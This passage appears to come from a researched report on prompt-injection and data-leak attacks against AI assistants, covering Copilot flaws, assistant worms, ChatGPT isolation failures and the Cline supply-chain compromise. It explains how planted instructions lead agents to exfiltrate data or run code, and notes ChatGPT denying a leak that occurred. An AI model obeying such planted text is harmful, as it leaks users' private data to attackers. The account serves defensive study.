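Microsoft has given little detail about what it changed. According to Reddy and Gujral, the changes strip certain links and embedded images from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using messages from outside the organisation in some contexts. Stripping links and images removes some of the ways an attacker could get data out, but the model could still follow instructions in the rest of the email. Where one of the new options applies, Copilot should not act on an outside email at all, but it may miss relevant information.

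There is no public evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a real company. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed its exploitation status as "none" in June 2025. According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft published its notice only for transparency.

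Microsoft was in the best position to check whether anyone had exploited EchoLeak, because it runs the service. Outsiders cannot easily verify its answer, and victims would probably have noticed at most a missing picture. Automated estimates don't help either. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. In November 2026 it still gave EchoLeak about 7%, higher than for 94% of catalogued flaws, although Microsoft had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier.

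EchoLeak was therefore a proof of concept: researchers showed that the attack worked but didn't use it on a victim. When Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its type, they mean that businesses were using the product. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia also calls it a first, but in the narrower sense that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could extract only limited data.

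### Three flaws that needed one click

In 2026 Varonis, a data security company, published three more flaws in Copilot services. Unlike EchoLeak, attacks using them began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Links to Copilot's web pages can contain a question. An attacker could write the question and send someone the link, and Copilot would treat the question as a request from the person who clicked.

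Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes the earliest of these, which affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The victim only had to click once. Copilot could then disclose the victim's name and location, details of recent files and earlier conversations, and whatever else it had stored about them. The leak could continue after the victim closed the tab, as the attacker's server sent new requests based on Copilot's earlier answers. Copilot's safeguard against putting personal data into web requests covered only the initial request.

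Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025, and Microsoft had patched it by 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central (2026). Businesses using Microsoft 365 Copilot were not at risk. iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* found no reports of exploitation and noted that the flaw had no CVE number.

SearchLeak used the same entry route against companies. It affected Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches an organisation's own material. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that after one click on a link, the attacker could obtain email, calendar entries and files from SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. Emails were especially valuable because they often contain login codes and password reset links. The Next Web (2026) points out that phishing filters were unlikely to flag a microsoft.com address.

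The attack also relied on two older kinds of web bug. Copilot removed dangerous content from its answers too late, and a Microsoft service on the list of approved sites would fetch outside addresses on request. Varonis advises developers to remove dangerous content as an answer is displayed, and to check whether any approved site can pass requests on. Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and lists it as fully mitigated, with no known exploitation and no action needed from customers.

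Microsoft gave SearchLeak and EchoLeak the same title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", but they are separate flaws that different companies found a year apart. EchoLeak needed the employee to receive an email and later ask a question, while SearchLeak needed a click and no question.

CoSnitch, published on 18 August 2026, was another attack on the consumer version of Copilot, although some news coverage placed it in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft's advisory lists the affected product as "Copilot Web". According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), one click could expose any Gmail, Google Drive, Calendar or OneDrive account that the user had connected, including the full text of emails. In one test, Copilot retrieved a message containing a password. Copilot itself revealed an undocumented feature of its links to the researchers while explaining why their attack would fail.

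CoSnitch could also alter Copilot's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. This required the victim to ask Copilot to summarise a web page that the attacker had prepared. Copilot could then store the attacker's instruction and apply it in every later conversation until the user found and deleted it, even if the user changed their password. Varonis had reported the flaws in December 2025, about eight months before they were patched. Neither company knew of any exploitation.

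Microsoft's scores for the two flaws with CVE numbers are hard to reconcile with the 9.3 it gave EchoLeak. It gave SearchLeak 6.5. NIST gave EchoLeak 7.5, and the components of that score match SearchLeak's except that SearchLeak required the victim to click, which accounts for the one-point difference. The rest of the gap between Microsoft's scores for SearchLeak and EchoLeak comes from its decision that SearchLeak had not changed the scope or affected integrity, although both flaws exposed the same kinds of company data. Microsoft gave CoSnitch 8.8, with high ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The memory changes could explain the integrity rating, but Varonis describes nothing that would have put Copilot out of service.

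Microsoft labelled both flaws Critical, although its guide for AI flaws would suggest Important because exploiting them requires a click. Microsoft seems to have given more weight to the data at risk.

### One cause or separate bugs

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (2026) describes several problems that its author reported to Microsoft starting in October 2025. In one demonstration, someone opened a shared Word document containing planted instructions and typed a greeting to Copilot. Copilot then searched the person's mailbox, found a particular email and displayed a preview that sent the email's contents out. Microsoft finished fixing that leak on 5 March 2026 and catalogued it as CVE-2026-24299.

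| Flaw | Product | How the attacker's text got in | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email that Copilot retrieved | An image in the displayed answer |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | A link that the user clicked | Web requests by Copilot itself |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | A link that the user clicked | An image in the displayed answer |
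| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | A link that the user clicked | Web requests by Copilot itself |
| CVE-2026-24299 | Microsoft 365 Copilot in Word and Excel | A shared document | A file that the displayed preview loaded |

All five have the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. In that sense they share a cause with each other and with leaks from other vendors' assistants, but Microsoft's engineers can't tell from this which piece of software to change.

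The three Varonis flaws share a more specific cause, which is that a clicked link delivers the attacker's text as the user's own request. Training a model to rank users above retrieved documents does not help when the software has already labelled the attacker as the user. In EchoLeak, the attacker's text entered the context as retrieved material, so a better-trained model might have given it less authority.

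This entry route is also much easier to close than email. Copilot could show the text from the link and wait for the user to submit it. Email has no equivalent remedy because the assistant has to read it. Web developers have long dealt with a similar problem, cross-site request forgery, in which a link or page makes a logged-in browser perform an action its user never intended.

The timing suggests that Microsoft repaired this common cause one product at a time. Varonis reported a harmful link in Copilot Personal in August 2025, and by December it had found another way to use such a link there. The company was surprised that the technique also worked in Enterprise Search, where it had expected stronger protections. A single rule for every Copilot link might have prevented all three flaws, though Microsoft may have had unpublished technical reasons for separate repairs.

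The routes by which data leaves are harder to block all at once. According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft now has more than 80 products called Copilot, and the list of approved sites varies with the page or program in which Copilot appears. An image that one program blocks might load in another. Some of the lists were also long and included sites meant for testing. Fixing how images are displayed would not have stopped Reprompt or CoSnitch, in which Copilot made the web requests itself.

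Given the history of these leaks, the EchoLeak fix was probably not the last one needed. Embrace The Red reported a leak through images in Bing Chat in 2023, and Microsoft was the first vendor to address it. The makers of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and others later fixed the same problem in their products. Three years later, new display features such as previews were reopening the route. Embrace The Red argues that vendors still focus on blocking the routes by which data leaves because that is the only defense they can realistically enforce. Closing a route protects users from every attack that depends on it, but a vendor has to check for new routes whenever it adds a feature that loads something from the internet.

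### From one assistant to the next

These attacks ended once the data reached the attacker. An assistant that also writes email could pass the attack on, because its output becomes input for the recipient's assistant. Greshake and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, and in 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a laboratory version. They called it Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988.

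*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiment. The researchers built a controlled system of email assistants that used RAG, and filled it with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose internal mail had become public. They then introduced a poisoned message, which an assistant stored automatically and later retrieved while drafting an unrelated email. The assistant copied the attacker's instructions into the draft and added sensitive details from the victim's context. The recipient's assistant then stored that email, so the process could repeat.

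In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. If that rate held everywhere, each compromised assistant would have to write to more than five others of the same type, on average, for the number of infections to grow. A busy office worker could easily send that many emails in a day. In practice the rate would vary, because many recipients would have no assistant, or one that used different software. The worm also needed assistants that stored, retrieved and processed incoming mail automatically.

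Later work has extended the idea beyond email. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration that spread between programming assistants through shared code repositories. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) used controlled research environments to study worms that move between different agent platforms. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the software's maintainers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested a different design inside a closed virtual network. This worm runs its own LLM to work out how to break into each new computer, so it does not need to deceive anyone's assistant.

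The evidence for self-spreading messages still comes from researchers' own tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (August 2026) states that Morris II showed such messages were feasible, but was not a worm found on public email systems. Researchers have found parts of the same chain in commercial products. The EchoLeak email could make Copilot retrieve it and leak data, but Copilot had no way to send the email to anyone else.

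## Private data crossing between ChatGPT accounts

The attacks on Copilot sent a person's or organisation's data to an outsider's server. With ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, data can also cross from one user to another, because unrelated people share the servers that run it. OpenAI has to keep each user's conversations, files and connected accounts separate from everyone else's, which engineers call isolation. An early and widely reported isolation failure involved neither an attacker nor the model.

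### A caching bug in March 2023

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of another person's conversations. If both people were active at about the same time, the first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in the other person's history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that connected the company's servers to a cache, a fast temporary store that saves them from querying the main database for every request.

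The servers kept a pool of open connections to the cache and reused them for different users. Each connection worked like a pair of queues, one for requests and one for answers. A server process would put in a request, take out the answer and return the connection to the pool. If the process cancelled its request after putting it in but before taking out the answer, the answer stayed in the connection. The next process to use that connection received an answer meant for somebody else.

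Most of these mismatches caused only an error, because the leftover data was of the wrong type. When the type happened to match, the server accepted the data as valid. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests, so these rare matches began to affect users.

Between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m., the bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the active subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. The details included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and only the last four digits of card numbers. Another subscriber could have seen them only by opening the subscription page during those nine hours or by receiving a misaddressed confirmation email. OpenAI therefore believes that extremely few people's details reached someone else.

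OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch that removed one cause of cached data reaching the wrong user. It also added a check on its own servers to confirm that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. The check is more valuable than the patch because it should catch a mismatch whatever the cause. OpenAI then searched its logs to identify the affected users and notify them.

### What a container can still reach

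Isolation between ChatGPT accounts now protects more data, because ChatGPT can write and run programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet, and users can connect it to Gmail and other accounts. The programs run in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to stop code from reaching other systems. ChatGPT's sandboxes are containers, which behave like small separate computers even when many share one machine.

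GPTs are customised versions of ChatGPT that people can build and publish for others. Each user gets a separate container, but Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes how, early on, all the GPTs that one person used shared the same container and storage. A stranger's GPT could therefore read or overwrite files that the person had uploaded while using a different GPT. OpenAI addressed the problem in May 2024.

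OpenAI also blocks the containers from connecting to the internet. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, reported in January that ordinary web requests from code failed. Package managers, the programs that install software libraries, still worked because they could use OpenAI's internal servers. In 2026, the security company Check Point published two findings about services the containers could still reach, one for looking up domain names and one for supplying libraries.

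### A route out through name lookups

The earlier finding appeared on 30 March in Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026). It concerned the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as a shop's web address into the numbers that computers use. If a DNS server does not know a name, it passes the query on until the query reaches a server that the name's owner controls. The query can therefore carry a little information to the owner, and the answer can carry information back, even if the computer that started the query cannot open outside connections.

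OpenAI had blocked direct connections from its containers but left domain name lookups working. The isolation between a user's container and the internet failed, so the stolen data went to an outside server and not to another ChatGPT account.

The victim had to bring the attacker's instructions into a conversation. One way was to paste in a prompt the attacker had published, perhaps as a productivity tip or a trick for unlocking paid features. The other was to use a GPT whose builder had hidden the instructions inside it. After that, each new message could leak the victim's words, text from uploaded files or the model's conclusions about them.

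Check Point tested the attack with a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The test user uploaded laboratory results that included a patient's name, described some symptoms and asked for help. The attacker's server received the name and the model's medical assessment. The assessment could be more useful to a thief than the original document because it is short and already interpreted. The user saw a normal consultation, and when asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said that it had not. Such a denial is poor evidence that nothing has leaked, because the model generates it without consulting a record of network traffic.

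The lookup route bypassed two protections. GPTs can legitimately send data out through a feature called Actions, which shows the user the destination and the data and asks for approval. OpenAI also does not let GPT builders read other people's conversations with their GPTs.

The model contributed to the leak by following the planted instructions and running code that made the lookups. According to Check Point, the model treated its container as unable to send anything out, so it did not classify a lookup as a transfer that needed the user's consent. Ranking the sources of instructions would not have helped much, because a pasted prompt counts as the user's own words, as does the text in the Copilot links, and a GPT builder's instructions normally rank above the user's.

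The rest was a network fault. Once the channel was open, Check Point could send commands directly to the container and receive the results, bypassing the model and its safety checks. A more cautious model might have refused to open the channel, but it could not have checked what passed through it afterwards.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published. The lookup route was probably still open in January, when Willison found that web requests failed, so a blocked web request is weak evidence that data cannot leave a sandbox. Check Point's article does not address whether anyone had used the route against real users.

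### A shared store that linked different accounts

On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research published a finding by Alexey Bukhteyev that involved two ChatGPT accounts. The containers fetched software libraries from an internal store running Artifactory, a commercial product. *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026) explains that the containers' credentials also let them attach notes to items in the store and read the notes already there.

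Containers belonging to different accounts could not communicate directly, but they all used the same store. Check Point wrote a note from one account's container and read it from another's moments later, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. Data too large for one note could be split across several. Check Point called this a "shared clipboard". This part of the finding is an ordinary access control error, and two people who wanted to exchange data could have used it without deceiving a model.

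To steal from someone, the attacker also had to plant an instruction in the victim's session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to do this: a pasted prompt, a rigged GPT, and a shared conversation that already contained the instruction. The shared conversation worked only if the victim sent a message in it, which could be an ordinary question. ChatGPT answered the question and, in the same turn, fetched a task the attacker had left in the store, carried it out, and put the result back there for the attacker's account to collect.

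In Check Point's test, the victim had connected Gmail to ChatGPT, and the attacker's account received the victim's email data. Divya notes that the same method could have exposed data from other connected services, such as Google Drive and Microsoft Teams.

The only visible sign was a label showing that ChatGPT had accessed Gmail, which appeared after it had read the mailbox. If ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app acts, had been on, a careful user might have wondered why ChatGPT needed their mail to answer an unrelated question. Many people would probably have approved it anyway, judging by how few of Anthropic's testers refused an openly dangerous command. Restricting outgoing internet requests, the main idea behind ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, would not by itself block a route that stayed inside OpenAI's systems.

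That route also makes the theft hard for an employer to notice. The security firm Security Arsenal points out that the traffic goes to ChatGPT, which most companies allow, and that nothing runs on the victim's computer for security software to find. In September 2025, the security company Radware had demonstrated a similar theft, ShadowLeak, in which an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send Gmail data to an outside server. Check Point's attacker needed only a second ChatGPT account instead of a server.

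OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the store out of service, and the channel had closed by the time Check Point published. News reports don't give an exact date for the fix. Any replacement needs to prevent one account's containers from writing anything that another account's containers can read.

Security Arsenal found no reports of real attacks when it wrote about the flaw, which had no CVE number. However, according to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), Check Point says it demonstrated the weakness before the activity that later led to a compromise of Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models, and that both cases originated in the same internal service. This is not evidence that anyone stole a ChatGPT user's mail. But if Check Point is right, the service was involved in a real incident as well as a laboratory test, which makes the absence of reported thefts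 less reassuring.

### A shared conversation that ran code in the reader's account

The flaw that Parameter Labs reported in October involved the links ChatGPT users can send to share a published conversation. Goyal (2026), in *Do the Math*, showed that opening such a link while signed in could run the attacker's code with the reader's own access to ChatGPT. The attack did not depend on deceiving a model, and the link, like the Copilot links, led to a genuine address.

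ChatGPT can turn code in a conversation into a small working web page, called a preview. Because a preview may contain anyone's code, ChatGPT displays it in a frame with a different web address from the rest of the site. Browsers prevent a page at one address from reading a page at another, and this barrier kept the preview from reading the ChatGPT page around it.

Browsers let the two pages exchange messages, which is safe as long as the receiving page checks who sent them. The shared conversation also contained an interactive graph, which ChatGPT drew by loading a mathematics library called MathLive into the main page. MathLive accepted messages about its on-screen keyboard without checking the sender. The preview could therefore send it new keyboard content. MathLive placed that content in the main page, where the browser treated it as part of ChatGPT.

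MathLive was a confused deputy in a sense close to Hardy's original one, because it used its permission to alter the main page on behalf of a preview that lacked that permission.

The last barrier was ChatGPT's content security policy, which, like Copilot's, limited what the page could load. It blocked scripts written directly into the page but allowed scripts from certain other companies' sites, and the attacker could get one of those sites to return a script of their choosing. An approved site had also undermined this kind of protection in SearchLeak.

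The attacker's code then ran in the victim's browser as part of ChatGPT. OpenAI's servers received what looked like normal requests from a signed-in user and answered them correctly. According to KIberblick's *ChatGPT* (2026), the test code read the credential that kept the user signed in, fetched the list of recent conversations, opened a private conversation and sent an excerpt to an outside server.

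Goyal describes the result as an account takeover, because the code could use the same interfaces as the ChatGPT website. The tests confirmed only that the code could list conversations, read one that the victim had never shared and send its contents out. The same access could also have allowed the code to change the account.

Later versions of the attack were much more practical than the first, which required the victim to connect an app that the researchers controlled. Parameter Labs then found that a single shared conversation could carry both the graph and the preview. In the most stable version, the victim opened the link and clicked ChatGPT's normal preview button. Another version opened the preview automatically. The researchers reproduced it three times in a separate account, and the code ran after about four and a half seconds.

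OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October 2026, and users did not have to do anything. Parameter Labs published its account two days later. O'Shei (2026), in *ChatGPT share links bypassed sandboxes through math embeds*, writes that OpenAI patched the flaw two days after disclosure, which fits the other dates only if "disclosure" means the private report. OpenAI rated the report P1 for severity and paid a $5,000 bounty, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, thought a bit low for such a serious vulnerability. Neither Willison nor O'Shei mentions an attack on a real user, but both were describing the research and had no access to OpenAI's logs.

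### What a better model would have prevented

In the October attack, ChatGPT wrote the preview page at the attacker's request in the attacker's own account, as it would for anyone. On the victim's side, no model read the conversation or chose an action, so neither training a model to ignore planted instructions nor filtering for them would have made a difference.

| Case | Did it depend on deceiving a model? | Conventional fault | Repair |
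|---|---|---|---|
| Caching bug, March 2023 | No, and there was no attacker | A reused connection returned another user's data | OpenAI patched the library and checked who owned the data |
| Check Point, March 2026 | Yes, to open the channel | Name lookups could carry data out of the container | OpenAI completed a fix on 20 February |
| Check Point, September 2026 | Yes, to read the victim's mail | Every account's containers could write to the same store | OpenAI took the store out of service |
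| Parameter Labs, October 2026 | No | The main page accepted messages from an untrusted preview | OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October |

In both of Check Point's attacks, OpenAI could have protected the victim by having the model refuse the planted instruction or by giving the container no way to pass the data on. The known fixes took the second approach, as vendors' fixes for such leaks usually do. Only the web page's own security could protect victims from the October flaw, which is a good reason to rate its severity as high, even though it has less to do with AI than the other two.

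Without the shared store, the mail in the September attack would not have reached the attacker's account. TechRadar gives the store too little weight when it says, following Check Point's description of the model as a "coerced insider", that the attack persuaded the agent instead of exploiting a vulnerability.

Chatbot sites can also disclose conversations without any of these barriers failing. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) examined the websites of 42 general-purpose, health, legal and educational chatbots, using a browser modified to trace each data transfer to the user action that caused it. Twenty-one sites sent conversation titles to outside advertising or analytics companies, and nine sent the exact words of users' prompts. Many sites also sent such companies users' email addresses, which could link a conversation to a named person.

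In that study, the data went to businesses whose scripts the operators had chosen to include, not to other users of the chatbot. The problem is common across the web, but it is worse in a chatbot because people type in their symptoms and legal troubles. The operator can fix it by removing the scripts or blocking their access to the conversation.

### Text that a model memorised in training

A model can also reveal one person's text to another, even when the isolation between accounts works, if that text was in its training data. Training adjusts the model's weights to predict the training text well, and the weights can end up encoding particular passages. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as this encoding, which leads the model to give a passage very high probability. Getting the model to reproduce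 the passage is called extraction.

The probability has to be very high because a model generates text one token at a time. If it has a 99% chance of producing the right token at each of 50 steps, it will reproduce the whole passage about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). With a 90% chance at each step, it will succeed about once in 200 attempts.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes a memorisation test used in many studies, including several from 2025. Researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50, and count a success if it produces the other 50 exactly. Models memorise parts of their training data but far from all of it. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues showed that simple jailbreaks could extract verbatim training text from earlier versions of ChatGPT.

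A reliable leak rate is hard to calculate from such tests. A test that requires an exact match misses a copy with one changed word, so it can understate the problem. In 2026, researchers have therefore begun to estimate the risk of near-verbatim copies as well.

The test can also overstate memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a model may produce a training passage because the passage is predictable or because the prompt reveals it. An earlier study had reported extracting a famous quotation by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The 2026 paper repeated this with Llama 2 13B, an older open model, and then got the same model to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The model could not have memorised Brunson's words, so extracting Gretzky's by the same method does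 not prove that it had memorised them. A sound test must compare the results with those for text the model has never seen.

These studies provide little evidence of how often a model repeats private messages. Researchers need the original text to recognise a copy, so they tend to test books and well-known quotations, which may appear in the training data many times. Models generally memorise repeated text more readily, so a private message that appears only once would be less likely to leak than a well-known quotation. But outsiders have no good way to measure the risk across everyone's messages.

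Memorisation needs a different remedy because memorised text is no longer a separate record with an owner. After the 2023 bug, OpenAI could check that each cached item matched the user requesting it. A model's weights are the same for every user and contain no label showing whose words contributed to a particular sentence, so an access check would have nothing to compare, and separating the containers would not help either.

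The most dependable protection is to keep private material out of the training data. Developers can also remove duplicate passages, which Lee, Ippolito and colleagues studied in 2022, and block outputs that match known text. Training a model to refuse is weaker, because the passage may still be in the weights. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) cites research from the same year in which fine-tuning (further training) activated verbatim recall of copyrighted books. If a developer discovers private text in a finished model, removing it reliably may mean retraining the model without it.

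The age of leaked text can help show whether the model memorised it or the isolation between accounts failed. A model cannot have memorised a message that someone wrote this morning, so if a stranger sees it this afternoon, the cause is probably broken isolation. Older text could have leaked either way. If the same opening words produce it again in unrelated accounts, memorisation becomes more likely, provided that the leaked text is not easy to guess.

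## The Cline release that installed unrequested software

The flaws in Copilot and ChatGPT exposed private data, but there is little public evidence that anyone except researchers exploited them. In February 2026, however, an attacker reached users by publishing an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI programming assistant. The release installed a second program on people's computers without asking them. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust and install. The attacker probably began by writing instructions to an AI agent in the title of a bug report.

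### How Cline publishes its software

Programmers use Cline as a code editor extension or as a separate command-line tool, Cline CLI. The company keeps the open-source code on GitHub, and it reaches users through three services.

An issue tracker is a public list of bug reports and requests. Anyone with a free GitHub account can usually open an issue in a public project by writing a title and a description. Popular projects receive many issues, and somebody has to sort them, ask for missing details and reply.

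An automated build turns source code into a program that people can install. It fetches the code and the libraries the code needs, runs tests, packages the result and may then publish it. GitHub's Actions service runs these steps on temporary computers whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a new issue or a set time each night. Each prepared list of steps is called a workflow. Downloading the same libraries every time is slow, so a workflow can store files in a cache for later runs to reuse.

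Users install Cline CLI with one command, which downloads the newest version from npm, the main registry for distributing finished JavaScript programs. Packages can include a script that runs automatically during installation. Publishers identify themselves to npm with a credential, often an access token, so anyone who obtains the token can publish under the project's name.

### Four boundaries between a stranger and a release

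On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Anthropic's model Claude read and responded to each new issue. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that a stranger could use this workflow to gain access to Cline's publishing credentials, and described how in *Clinejection* (2026).

The outermost boundary separated the public from the agent's context. Cline had set an option that let anyone with a GitHub account trigger the agent, and the workflow copied the issue's title into the agent's instructions. The outsider's text therefore appeared in the same passage as Cline's directions and was not marked as tool output.

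Cline also should not have let the agent run programs or edit files on the temporary computer, because sorting bug reports requires neither. When Khan tried the attack on a copy of the project, Claude ran a program of his choosing in every test, though it could not see what the program would do. In November 2025, Willison had worried about agents that can both read untrusted text and change state.

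Cline had taken some precautions. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the workflow could only read the project's code and write to issues. The only secret it could reach directly was the key through which Cline paid for Claude. If the temporary computer had been properly isolated, the only harm might have been a large bill for Claude.

But the triage workflow shared its cache with the workflow that published a preview version of Cline every night. The nightly release reused libraries from that cache, so someone who tampered with them through the triage workflow could run their own code during the release. The shared access was easy to overlook because GitHub gave it even to workflows that didn't reference the cache.

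The last boundary was between the preview and the version most people use. The nightly workflow held credentials for npm and for two editor extension marketplaces, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. Both marketplaces tie a credential to the publisher, and npm ties it to the package, so a credential meant for previews could also publish ordinary releases. Cline told Khan that maintainers had to approve its production releases, but that approval was part of Cline's own process, and someone who stole a credential could bypass it by publishing directly to the registry.

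Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that none of these weaknesses was new. Snyk, a security company that has a partnership with Cline, compares the case with the December 2024 attack on the Ultralytics AI library, in which attackers also entered through an automated build and published malicious packages. Unlike that attack, the one on Cline could begin with an ordinary English sentence. In the Nx compromise of August 2025, AI tools became involved at the end of the attack, on the victims' own computers.

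### From the private report to the unauthorised version

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote again on 8 January, sent a message to Cline's chief executive on 18 January and made a final attempt on 7 February. He received only a ticket number in response. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. It also stopped its publishing workflows from using the cache and began to replace its credentials.

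The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every publishing credential. It had also checked all releases since 21 December, including 41 versions on npm, and found none that was unauthorised.

The check of past releases appears to have been right, but the exposed npm token still worked because Cline had deleted the wrong one. Cline had then looked at npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed none active but did not list the exposed token. Trying the old token and confirming that npm rejected it would have been a more reliable test.

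At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline CLI. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later. The release came from a user account instead of Cline's automated build, lacked the signed record of origin that earlier releases had, and contained a new installation script. It remained the current version for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean one at 11:23 a.m. Cline marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes after that.

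Snyk writes that the attacker exploited "the same flaw" eight days after Khan's disclosure. This is slightly misleading, because the vulnerable workflow no longer existed by then. The attacker needed only a credential that someone had stolen earlier and that Cline had failed to revoke.

### What reached users' computers

The program was identical to the previous release, but the added script installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, open files and browse the web for its user. People who installed version 2.3.0 had not agreed to have this second agent on their computers. Cline says the release delivered no malicious code, and many people install OpenClaw deliberately.

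Security companies disagreed about the danger. Likhith warned that OpenClaw normally sets up a background service, which could give an attacker lasting access. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found that the compromised release neither installed nor started this service, and thought the attack was closer to a prank. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline reported no evidence that user data had been exposed.

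The official advisory rated the incident as low severity, which made the security researcher Michael Bargury suspicious enough to investigate. He considered its severity "as high as it gets". The low rating fits the actual harm from OpenClaw, which seems to have been small, but an attacker who could add that script could have added one that stole passwords. The same attack could also have exposed the credentials for publishing Cline's editor extension, which had more than five million installations, many of which update automatically. Cline had replaced those credentials successfully and found no unauthorised release of the extension.

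StepSecurity recorded about 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) passed on a blog post whose headline gave that figure as a number of computers. A registry counts how often it sends out a file, not how many computers install it. An automated build may download the same package on every run and then delete the temporary machine. Security companies download packages to inspect them, and other services copy them without running them. The count can also be lower than the number of computers affected, since a company that keeps its own copy of a package can install it on many computers after one download.

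Plate's figures suggest that download traffic was normal. Users and machines downloaded Cline CLI 418,545 times in the 30 days up to 17 February, an average of about 4,650 downloads every eight hours. The 4,000 downloads are thus roughly what npm would have sent out in that time anyway. Nobody has published how many went to people's own computers, but some certainly did. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* quotes Microsoft's security researchers, who saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

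### Was the issue title the way in?

Khan had shown that an attacker could steal the credentials by writing an issue, but this does not prove that this attacker did so. By the time he published on 9 February, he had noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February. They matched the traces left by a known tool for tampering with cached files, which Khan had written himself. He concluded that someone had probably altered the cache. He called the triage agent "the most obvious path" for the attacker to have got in, but said that this was unclear.

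*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reports much stronger evidence, a deleted issue that Bargury recovered after the unauthorised release from an archive of public GitHub activity. An account whose name imitated one of GitHub's own had opened the issue late on 27 January, US Eastern time. The issue's title contained instructions to the triage agent, copied from Khan's tests, and directed it to code that the account controlled. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". It opened and closed more test issues over the following days.

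The copying also explains how the attacker could have used Khan's method almost two weeks before Khan published it. Khan had tested the attack on his own public copy of the project, where his test issues had been visible since 2 January. He later said that someone else had found his demonstration there and used it against Cline to get the credentials, according to a statement quoted in Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*.

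The order of events is consistent with an attacker using the instructions planted in Cline's tracker to steal the token. The issue appeared first, the nightly releases began to fail a few days later, someone claimed to hold live credentials on 10 February, and someone used one of those credentials to publish the release a week later. It would be an odd coincidence if somebody else had stolen the token by an unrelated route.

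The evidence of how the credentials were stolen is incomplete. Bargury could not recover the scripts that the issue pointed to, so the public record does not show what they did. He dates the compromise of the credentials to the minute the issue was opened, but that is only when the attempt began. Neither Khan nor Bargury published a log of what the agent ran that night, which would be the best evidence. Cline's post-mortem explains what an attacker could have done through the issue title and says that a third party used the token, but it does not describe the theft itself. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody had publicly confirmed the exact method.

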